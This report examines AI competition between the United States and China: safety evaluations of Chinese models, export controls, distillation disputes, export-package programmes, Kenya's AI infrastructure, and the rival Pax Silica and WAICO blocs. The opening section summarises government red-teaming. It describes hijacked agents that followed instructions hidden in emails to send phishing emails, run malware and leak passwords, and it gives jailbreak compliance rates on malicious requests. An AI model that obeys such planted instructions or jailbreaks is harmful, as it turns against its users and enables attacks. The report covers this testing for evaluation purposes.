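CAISI's first large study of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test was for agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

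CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, so the twelvefold gap of 2025 no longer describes the best Chinese models. CAISI hid 31 publicly known hijacking attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them worked. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious task, so it is weak evidence of how GLM-5.2 would fare against a determined attacker.

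GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten technical tasks that involved building attack software, without saying that the purpose was malicious, it refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers from downloaded weights, but tested the American models' safeguards as the public gets them, including any separate filters their developers run. Some of the American advantage may therefore come from the filters rather than the models. A ministry that downloads GLM-5.2 would have to add its own filters. Anyone can remove GLM-5.2's refusals by altering its weights, as with any open-weight model, including American ones.

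In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay.

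In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. Another government may want to check this result, because CAISI decided which narratives counted as misleading and the Commerce Secretary presented the study as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That government would need its own questions in its own languages, since a model can answer differently in Swahili and in English. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers ability, security and safeguards but not political slant. The 2025 figure is therefore still CAISI's main published number on political slant, although DeepSeek has since replaced the models tested.

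Tests like these matter more because outsiders can't see how the developers trained the models. Nvidia, which offers Kimi K3 to its customers, lists the size, sources and labelling of the model's training data as undisclosed. Users can run and test a model whose weights are published, but they can't search its training data for a deliberate slant or a hidden flaw.

### Downloaded models and services hosted in China

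If a model is biased, easy to hijack or poor at refusing harmful requests, the fault is in its weights, so it remains wherever the model runs. Users can reduce the risk by fine-tuning the model, filtering its answers, or not giving it access to passwords and email.

Using a Chinese company's app or online service brings further risks. The company, which is subject to Chinese law, receives the user's questions and can store them, and it can suddenly change the model or close the account. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 don't cover these risks, and CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might behave differently from the weights it tested. A ministry can avoid these risks by running the Chinese model's weights itself or renting the model from a local or European host.

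In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models, though agencies can request exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). An American firm's software could therefore fall under the ban even if it runs entirely in the United States. Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) reports that the order does not apply to private use and that agencies may find it hard to trace every product that contains DeepSeek.

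Congress is considering wider bans. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would bar the Defense Department from using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and several other Chinese companies, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The bill would also restrict derivatives, including models that a third party has fine-tuned or compressed. If it became law, a software company in Nairobi or Warsaw that built its product on Alibaba's Qwen could lose the Pentagon as a customer. Kenya and Poland could still use Qwen at home, but their exporters would have a reason to choose an American open-weight model such as Beam, which the start-up Reflection AI released in October.

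### What the supplier keeps after release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of the income from the model's users. It also cannot switch off downloaded copies or keep a record of how people use them.

The developer of an open-weight model still controls future versions. A ministry that has built its chatbot on Qwen will find it easiest to upgrade to the next Qwen, because its staff know how the model behaves and have written their instructions and tests around it. If Alibaba didn't release the weights for that version, or charged for it, the ministry would have to spend time adapting another model or keep using its old one.

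Popular models also become defaults, because developers write guides and tools for them, so newcomers start with them. Products built on a model inherit its original developer's choices, such as how it answers questions about Taiwan, as well as its weaker performance in some languages. People who use these products may never learn which model they are using.

Other Chinese companies may gain more from these models than the developers do. Olander expects Huawei and ZTE to do well selling hardware and support for the models, particularly in emerging markets where they already run much of the telecoms network. Such equipment is harder to replace than a model, so a country that adopts both Qwen and Huawei's cloud becomes more dependent than one that only downloads Qwen.

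### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to Rong, the draft would restrict the core technology of any large language model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. The American Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of closed models from the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

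The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Rong concludes that V4 Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt, although V4 Pro ranks in the top ten and the other two have more than two trillion parameters. ERNIE 5.0 is as large but closed, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption.

Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. But installing an unpublished model abroad, for instance in a foreign government's own data centre, could require a licence. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) adds that the rules could be easier on Chinese companies that install models in their own clouds abroad. A government that wanted a closed Chinese model under its own control would therefore face more obstacles than one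 willing to rent it from Alibaba.

The rules also cover sales of technology and companies. In 2025, the Chinese start-up Manus moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026, and Rong sees the case as an important reason for the new controls. The draft would require a licence to export a complete system for a computing cluster of more than 10,000 AI chips.

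The exemption may not cover new open-weight models as it does existing ones, because a new model is not yet public when its developer uploads it. The commerce ministry has said that exports of open-source technology could qualify for automatic licences. The final wording matters to foreign users because, if it requires a licence for a first release, Beijing could delay or refuse that release. The consultation closed on 15 November, and until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies.

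Officials had considered going further. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes private talks that began in June 2026 about foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, and the talks also covered unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Beijing was still weighing restrictions on some leading models in August, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*.

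Xi Jinping offers open models to other countries as an alternative to American services, and closing the best ones would weaken that offer. But the same models can help foreign hackers attack Chinese networks, and the commerce ministry lists malicious software among its reasons for the draft. The October proposal protects existing releases but still allows the government to withhold later ones.

### The distillation dispute

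American companies accuse Chinese developers of building their models partly by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records its answers and, if possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. This costs much less than developing the same skills through its own research. The American companies' terms of service forbid distillation, although it doesn't involve stealing weights.

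In October 2026, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models. According to Zhou, Anthropic responded by stopping customers from editing the record of a conversation, because editing it could draw out the model's reasoning. It also began cutting the quotas of suspected distillers or banning them. The company says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts and reduced the reasoning that outsiders can extract by 90 to 99 per cent.

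Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and banned accounts don't show how much Claude contributed to any particular Chinese model. Axios reported in June that researchers at Graphistry, a software company, had suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

A delay at Z.ai is better evidence of distillation. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Those safeguards wouldn't have delayed a company that didn't distil American models. However, the source is anonymous, and the delay doesn't show how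 much of GLM-5.5's ability would have come from American models' answers.

China rejects the broader charge that its companies owe their progress to theft. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as crediting "long-term commitment to basic research and sustained investment in innovation". The ministry was responding to the DeepSeek order and to U.S. sanctions, and its statement doesn't mention distillation. According to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026), the sanctions target five companies linked to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets. Both accounts could be partly true, since Chinese developers have published original work on making models cheaper to train and run, and a company that does good research can also copy a rival's answers.

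The American limits on renting chips abroad, in force since 19 November, could delay the next Chinese models for foreign users and push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. Users of Kimi K3 might then wait longer for a better model while American closed models continued to improve.

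## Government programmes that sell a complete AI stack

The US government's American AI Exports Program promotes ready-made packages of chips, models and software to foreign buyers. In November 2026, the Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia that will offer them. No country had publicly bought a package by early December. China has no single programme of this kind. Its state banks lend money for projects that Chinese companies build, and Huawei sells telecoms networks, cloud services and a small number of AI chips.

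### What a package contains

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 with an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The detailed rules came nine months later in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each consortium must offer hardware or cloud services, data pipelines, models, security and applications, but the buyer doesn't have to take all five.

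The package from Salesforce, an American business software company, is mostly a rented service. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), it runs on Salesforce's own cloud system and uses Informatica software to manage the data. The customer's AI agents use models from Salesforce or other companies. A ministry that bought this package would get a complete service but would probably own none of the machines.

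For hardware, the target is for at least 51 per cent of the value to come from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and related services. TSMC makes most leading AI chips in Taiwan, so a package built around Nvidia chips could miss the target, depending on how much of Nvidia's price counts as an American input. Officials can still approve a package that misses the target if they judge it to be in the national interest.

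The rules on Chinese involvement are stricter. Companies from "countries of concern", chiefly China, can't be members, subcontractors or local partners. A consortium must disclose any hardware from such companies, which suggests officials might accept some Chinese parts, such as power supplies. But they won't approve a package containing an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, which excludes Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. The rules don't mention models that other developers have built from Chinese ones, such as the Emirati K2 Think.

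Companies from other countries can join a consortium, but an American company must lead it. A foreign company can be the main hardware supplier or provide its own closed model only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its home country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of the French developer Mistral supplying the models in a package for France. An open-weight model from a country such as France doesn't need this exception if an American company installs, fine-tunes and supports it.

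### The first 33 consortia

The executive order set a deadline of October 2025 for the call for proposals, but the Commerce Department didn't open it until 1 April 2026. Consortia had submitted 78 applications when it closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports Program* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected, as IANS (2026) reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*. But GPPi notes that former Commerce officials told Politico it was far fewer than expected. It is hard to judge the quality of the offers from this number alone, because one company can join several consortia.

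The department meant to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application. It announced the first 33 choices on 16 November, about two months past that target even for applications that arrived on the last day. It had no fixed scoring formula and no limit on the number of packages. GPPi warns that such wide discretion leaves room for cronyism. It also criticises the call because it gives little direction on which countries to prioritise.

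Applicants didn't need a buyer. American diplomats will now present the listed packages to foreign governments and companies as a menu. A second round of applications opened on 30 November for "on-demand" consortia, which companies form in response to a specific deal. These need to cover only the layers that the deal requires, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

A week after the first 33 choices, the United States announced a much larger chip deal, apparently outside the programme. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the United States will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The announcement doesn't mention the exports programme or any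 of its consortia.

### What the US government offers a consortium

A consortium on the list can get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licence applications and referrals to government lenders. The International Trade Administration promises only "one or more" of the benefits it lists, and only when officials think this serves American interests. It does not guarantee an export licence or a loan.

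Faster licence review helps most in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, where local companies have needed a licence for advanced chips since November. A Kenyan company usually doesn't need one, so it would care more about price and financing.

Two agencies would probably provide most of the money. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods and guarantees their loans, and the International Development Finance Corporation invests in developing countries and insures projects there. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, puts their combined funding at about $305 billion over six years, or roughly $51 billion a year. By comparison, the largest American cloud companies expect to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026. The agencies' money also has to pay for roads, power stations and other projects, and the Export-Import Bank has signalled that it may put all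 of its remaining $100 billion into energy and critical minerals.

Smaller sums could still matter where a project is too risky for a private lender. DFC insurance, for example, covers losses from expropriation, currency problems and conflict, and might persuade a bank to finance a data centre in Nigeria. The US Trade and Development Agency, which pays for feasibility studies, says every dollar it spent in fiscal year 2024 led to $231 in American exports. That figure probably includes some sales that would have happened without the agency.

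The same doubt applies to the whole programme. American companies already account for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States, according to IFP. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the programme should serve foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. CNAS (2025) recommended spending public money only on strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver. By that standard, selling a package in Indonesia against a cheaper Chinese bid would be good evidence that the programme works, but a sale in Germany would show little.

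Diplomats' time is also scarce. The US government spent a year in intensive talks with the United Arab Emirates before their AI agreements of May 2025, and IFP doubts the government could hold such talks with dozens of countries at once. In July 2026, officials were already warning of staff shortages at the Commerce and State departments.

### Chinese loans and Huawei equipment

China has given state grants or loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Chan and Tang report this count from AidData, a research lab at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. The seven leading recipients they name are Bangladesh and six African countries: Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya.

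China publishes few records of individual loans, so AidData normally pieces them together with a method it calls Tracking Underreported Financial Flows. Its researchers look for projects in loan contracts, government debt records, embassy websites and news reports in several languages. They compare the sources for each project and record the lender, borrower, amount and purpose. The method finds many loans that neither government has announced, but it can miss secret ones, and a signed loan doesn't always lead to a working project.

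AidData's count of 77 countries shows how widely China finances digital projects, not how many countries have bought a Chinese AI stack. Its definition of an AI project is broad. A camera network that recognises number plates uses AI, and a government data centre could enable AI even if it mostly stores tax records, so the count may include projects that began long before ChatGPT. It also gives a country with one small grant the same weight as a country with several large loans. It excludes purely commercial sales, such as a phone company buying Huawei equipment with its own money.

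The terms of the loans help Chinese suppliers. China's Export-Import Bank normally requires a Chinese contractor on projects that it funds with its cheapest loans, and at least half of the purchases must come from China. This resembles the American 51 per cent target, but the Chinese condition is attached to funding, while an American consortium is listed as an option and still has to arrange its financing.

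Huawei has often been the contractor for digital projects. By a common estimate, it built about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks. It has also opened cloud data centres in South Africa and Egypt, so it can offer AI services to governments and phone companies that already know its engineers.

Huawei has sold far fewer AI chips abroad. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company had offered a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips to potential customers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not closed a deal. An announcement that year of an Ascend project in Malaysia also proved premature. Huawei's production has grown since then but is still limited. By Epoch AI's estimates, Qatar alone could receive almost as many American chips through 2028 as Huawei will make 950DT chips in 2026.

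China may not need many chips to win smaller customers. IFP expects it to compete in poorer countries by bundling modest numbers of chips with other equipment, such as telecoms networks. A tax office that wants a chatbot and a better internet connection might find such a bundle more useful than an American package designed for a large data centre.

### Kenya's AI stack

Kenya is among AidData's leading recipients, and American companies sell there too. Its AI services depend on suppliers from both powers:

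| Layer | American suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Kenyan and other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | | Drilling of some geothermal wells | KenGen, the state-controlled power company |
| Telecoms networks | | Huawei, for much of the national fibre network and mobile equipment | Safaricom, the largest phone company; Nokia, for part of its 5G network |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon and Microsoft, mostly from abroad | Huawei, which built the state data centre at Konza | Private data centres in Nairobi |
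| Chips | Nvidia, mostly in rented machines abroad | | |
| Models | ChatGPT and Meta's Llama | Qwen and DeepSeek, by download or online | Swahili versions of foreign models |
| Applications | ChatGPT | The software behind M-Pesa, Safaricom's payment service | Services from local companies and charities |

Chinese loans paid for much of Kenya's digital infrastructure. Huawei extended the national fibre network with money from China's Export-Import Bank. In 2019 the government agreed to a Chinese-financed project worth about $170 million for the data centre and other systems at Konza, a new technology city outside Nairobi. These projects gave Huawei a strong position in the lower layers of the AI stack before most Kenyans had used a chatbot.

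That position has not led Kenyans to use Chinese AI. In a 2025 DataReportal survey, about 42 per cent of Kenyan internet users said they had used ChatGPT in the past month, the highest share of any country surveyed. Many of their questions presumably travelled over Huawei equipment. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, trained Meta's Llama further on Swahili to answer pregnant women's questions by text message, although the phone networks that carry the messages use some Chinese equipment.

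The largest American project in Kenya, a data centre from Microsoft and G42, has stalled. It was eventually meant to use one gigawatt of electricity, while Kenya's peak demand is about 2.4 gigawatts. IFP cites the project as a reason to match packages to demand and offer smaller ones where appropriate. For example, a few racks of chips in an existing Nairobi data centre could run a national health chatbot and would be easy to power.

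Kenya could buy an American package and keep its Huawei equipment. The programme's rules exclude Chinese companies from the package but don't require the buyer to remove Chinese equipment elsewhere. The Swahili health service could move to an American package and still reach patients over the same phone network.

### Whether one layer ties a customer to the rest

IFP's clearest case for lock-in is its argument for cloud services. A customer who buys chips pays once and can then run Chinese software on them, while one who rents an American cloud pays every month for computing power, software tools and applications that work together. A Chinese company would have to match several layers at once to replace that service. The American operator can also check who its customers are, record roughly how they use the machines and cut off anyone who breaks the rules.

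The power to cut off a customer is an advantage for the US government, but it is also one of the main reasons a buyer might refuse. IFP suggests building data centres in the customer's country and using confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. These measures would help keep a hospital's records private, but they would not stop an American company from closing the hospital's account if the US government ordered it to.

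How closely a customer is tied to a supplier depends on which layers it buys. Leaving a cloud provider means rebuilding much of the system, whereas a customer with Nvidia chips can switch between Llama and Qwen without replacing them. Telecoms equipment ties a customer to almost no particular model, because a network carries ChatGPT as easily as DeepSeek. Huawei's strong position in African telecoms may help it sell cloud services through its existing contacts and loans, but judging by Kenya, it seems to have little effect on which chatbot people use.

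Buyers also have reasons to mix suppliers. A government may already own a data centre, need only a language model, or want an American system for its army and a cheaper Chinese one for its schools. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, told Chan and Tang that even Japan, a close American ally, will not reject Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". CNAS has called for affordable projects that fit each country's aims and limits. The Commerce Department's on-demand round partly answers this call, since a consortium can now offer, for example, only a model and its security software.

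Letting countries combine American layers with those of other suppliers would weaken the lock-in the full package is meant to create, but it might win more customers. For Kenya, a small American cloud contract is easier to accept than a complete stack, because the country can keep its Chinese-built networks and data centre and cancel the contract later. The first on-demand deals will show whether buyers prefer to mix suppliers, and whether American officials attach conditions to the layers bought elsewhere.

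GPPi raises the possibility that the United States could set conditions, for instance by giving a country access to restricted chips or models only if it bought American technology across the whole stack. The published rules contain no such condition. An earlier American campaign, the Clean Network initiative, pressed countries to keep Chinese companies out of their 5G networks, with mixed results. Kenya's largest phone company, for example, still used Huawei equipment for its 5G network.

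## Pax Silica, WAICO and Kazakhstan's membership of both

Pax Silica is an American-led group of 25 countries and the European Union that cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese-led body for cooperation on AI and its governance. Thirty-eight countries have signed up as founders. Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks in the summer of 2026.

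Although Pax Silica is based on a non-binding declaration and WAICO on a treaty, the United States warns its partners against taking a serious part in both, while China says WAICO's members remain free to work with anyone. Kazakhstan has faced no visible consequences for ignoring the American warning, but it needs American export licences for the chips in a planned data-centre project worth up to $10 billion.

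### What Pax Silica's members signed

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The text, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, is about a page long. It sets no budget and creates no secretariat, voting rules or procedure for expelling a member. The US State Department coordinates the work under Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs.

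Most of the declaration is about investment and joint projects, but some passages concern security. The members "seek" to build only networks and data centres that are free from control by "entities of concern". They also intend to coordinate how they enforce their rules on sensitive technology, cooperate on screening investments, and act against dumping by state-backed industries. The declaration never names China. Read literally, the passage on networks would rule out a Huawei data centre, but a government that built one anyway would not break any legal obligation.

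In return, the members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Asia Times sees this as attractive to countries uneasy about American protectionism, but notes that the declaration contains no concrete proposals on rare-earth supplies.

So far the promise has not given members easier access to chips. Companies in Singapore, a founding signatory, need a licence for advanced chips, as do those in Qatar, the Emirates and Kazakhstan, which signed later. Companies in Kenya, which never signed, usually don't need one. The countries that the American export rule added in November don't follow the two groupings either. They include Singapore as well as Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members of WAICO.

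Pax Silica has little money of its own. In early 2026, the United States announced plans to put $250 million into an investment consortium for energy and critical minerals. In December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still described the fund as a proposal. It questioned who would finance and monitor both the fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. Even if the fund goes ahead, it will be a fortieth of the maximum value of Kazakhstan's data-centre deal. A country that joins for the investment is counting mainly on private companies and on separate agreements with Washington.

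Thirty-five countries have also signed a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026. It concerns wider access to AI, faster development and deployment, and better digital infrastructure, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Signatories also commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's summary in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government can therefore support the American approach to regulation without joining the supply-chain grouping.

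Two of the most important places in the chip supply chain have not signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most leading AI chips, attended the first summit as a guest. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, takes part as a "non-signing partner". Dutch officials and companies have worried that closer alignment would bring new limits on ASML's sales to China. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a way to strengthen supply chains and create business opportunities, but critics in Europe fear losing some freedom over export controls.

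### What WAICO's founders signed

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

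Sun Nan and Zhou Rui, reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, describe WAICO's planned work in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The priority is helping developing countries use AI, through training, joint research and technical cooperation. WAICO will also match countries that need AI products with those that can supply them, and encourage open-source development. It promises to support the United Nations in global governance.

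The agreement covers the organisation's structure, decision-making and conditions of membership, but Sun and Zhou don't describe the organs or voting rules, or give a budget. They report that membership will not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. That wording allows some limits, but nothing in their account resembles a duty to buy Chinese technology or give up American chips.

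WAICO could favour Chinese suppliers less directly, through technical standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards and making systems interoperable among WAICO's main functions. If members wrote standards based on Chinese products into their public tenders, Chinese companies would find it easier to win contracts. American companies could still compete, but they might have to adapt their products first.

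Of WAICO's first 29 founders, twelve are Asian and ten are African, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela signed from Latin America, and Russia, Belarus and Serbia from Europe. Eight more countries, including Iran, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). An American official weighing a chip licence for a WAICO member might reasonably ask what that country's engineers will share with Russian or Iranian colleagues in joint research.

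| Date | Countries signing the Pax Silica Declaration | Countries signing the WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States | |
| January–February 2026 | Emirates, India, Qatar | |
| March–May 2026 | Finland, Norway, Philippines, Sweden | |
| 23–26 June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal (and the EU) | |
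| 16 July 2026 | | 29 countries, including Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia |
| 30–31 July 2026 | Italy | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |

WAICO is not yet operating. Countries that sign a treaty of this kind normally have to ratify it before it binds them. China's legislature ratified the WAICO treaty on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify, that WAICO now had 38 founding members, and that China was still working to get the organisation running (Cao Jiayue and Sun Nan, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

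The other founders, including Kazakhstan, had therefore made a political commitment by then but not yet a legal one. This means a government under American pressure can quietly put off ratification for years while keeping its title as a founder.

### The San Francisco Declaration

In mid-November 2026, Helberg gathered some of Pax Silica's members in San Francisco, and ten countries signed a second declaration, this one centred on security. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

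Maxwell (2026) explains in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that the signatories want to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure. The technology includes software, materials, components and manufacturing knowledge, especially where it could give a hostile country a military or intelligence advantage. The infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and communications networks. The signatories will also coordinate against economic coercion and rely less on vulnerable suppliers.

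Five working groups are to turn this into policy. They cover innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, "security hubs" and AI resilience. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The commitments that Maxwell describes also do not prevent a company in Tokyo or Delhi from running a Chinese open-weight model.

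The working groups could still lead to stricter rules. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that the initiative is meant to combat unauthorised transfers and misuse. American investigators needed Singapore's help in the Megaspeed case. A standing group of officials who share shipping records and customer lists would make such cases easier to pursue, but it is not yet known whether the working groups will share this information.

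Fifteen of the 25 countries in Pax Silica were not among the first signatories. The countries expected to sign within days included Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, but not Kazakhstan or the Philippines. Singapore signed just weeks after saying it was considering joining WAICO, so the American side evidently did not treat that interest as a reason to exclude it.

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The declaration restricts no trade, so "blockading" is too strong, but "exclusive" is more accurate because the group chooses its members and aims to keep technology from outsiders.

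### The Philippine industrial zone

The Philippines signed the Pax Silica Declaration in April 2026 and agreed to host an industrial zone for chips, electronics and AI in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. The planned zone covers about 16 square kilometres. Maxwell reports government estimates that it could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, enough for 600,000 people at 150 litres each.

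Farmers, students and activists say the zone could strain scarce supplies of water and electricity and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. More than 70 organisations have formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica. In November, tens of thousands of people protested around a regional summit that President Trump attended. Police used force and made mass arrests. Kapatid, a group that supports political prisoners, says their number rose from 551 to 857 in one day.

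The Philippine government hopes that foreign factories will help the country move from exporting raw materials to more skilled and profitable manufacturing. Ceferino Rodolfo, a trade under secretary, said the companies would have to make up for the social costs they caused, without extra subsidies. Opponents think the country will supply nickel and copper while the profitable work stays abroad.

The two governments have also disagreed in public about whose law would apply. In May, Joshua Bingcang, who heads the state agency developing the site, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He said the Philippines had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. The State Department later declined to explain the difference between the two accounts.

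Pax Silica may also carry security risks. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* argues that the initiative could alter the region's security arrangements as well as its trade. Philippine critics say that factories important to the American supply chain could become targets in a war.

These burdens come from the project that the Philippine government accepted after joining, not from the Pax Silica Declaration, which doesn't require any member to provide land, water or a special legal zone. Other signatories have avoided such disputes so far by offering less, or by offering something they already had, as Japan does with its chip industry. But a poorer country that joins to attract factories will probably have to provide land and power for them, and local people may bear much of the burden before they see any jobs.

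### How Kazakhstan joined both

Kazakhstan, a country of about 21 million people between Russia and China, has large reserves of critical minerals and cheap electricity. In late June 2026, its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington for the country to join Pax Silica. The US government welcomed Kazakhstan as the first member in Central Asia and drew attention to its minerals.

Three weeks later, Madiyev signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, spoke at an AI conference there the next day and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua had good reason to highlight his praise, but because Tokayev gave the speech in person, he can't easily dismiss his country's signature as a formality.

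It was harder for Kazakhstan to stay out of WAICO because its neighbours Russia, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan all signed on the same day. If WAICO does write technical standards, Kazakhstan will want a say in those that its main neighbours use. According to Chan and Tang, Pax Silica instead offers technology partnerships, manufacturing jobs and a place in the supply chain.

Investment also comes from both sides. In 2026, the Kazakh government signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data center valley". Kazakh officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the maximum value of a multi-year project and the second is one year's investment across all industries. Xi Jinping and Tokayev also met in July to expand cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's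 programme of infrastructure projects abroad.

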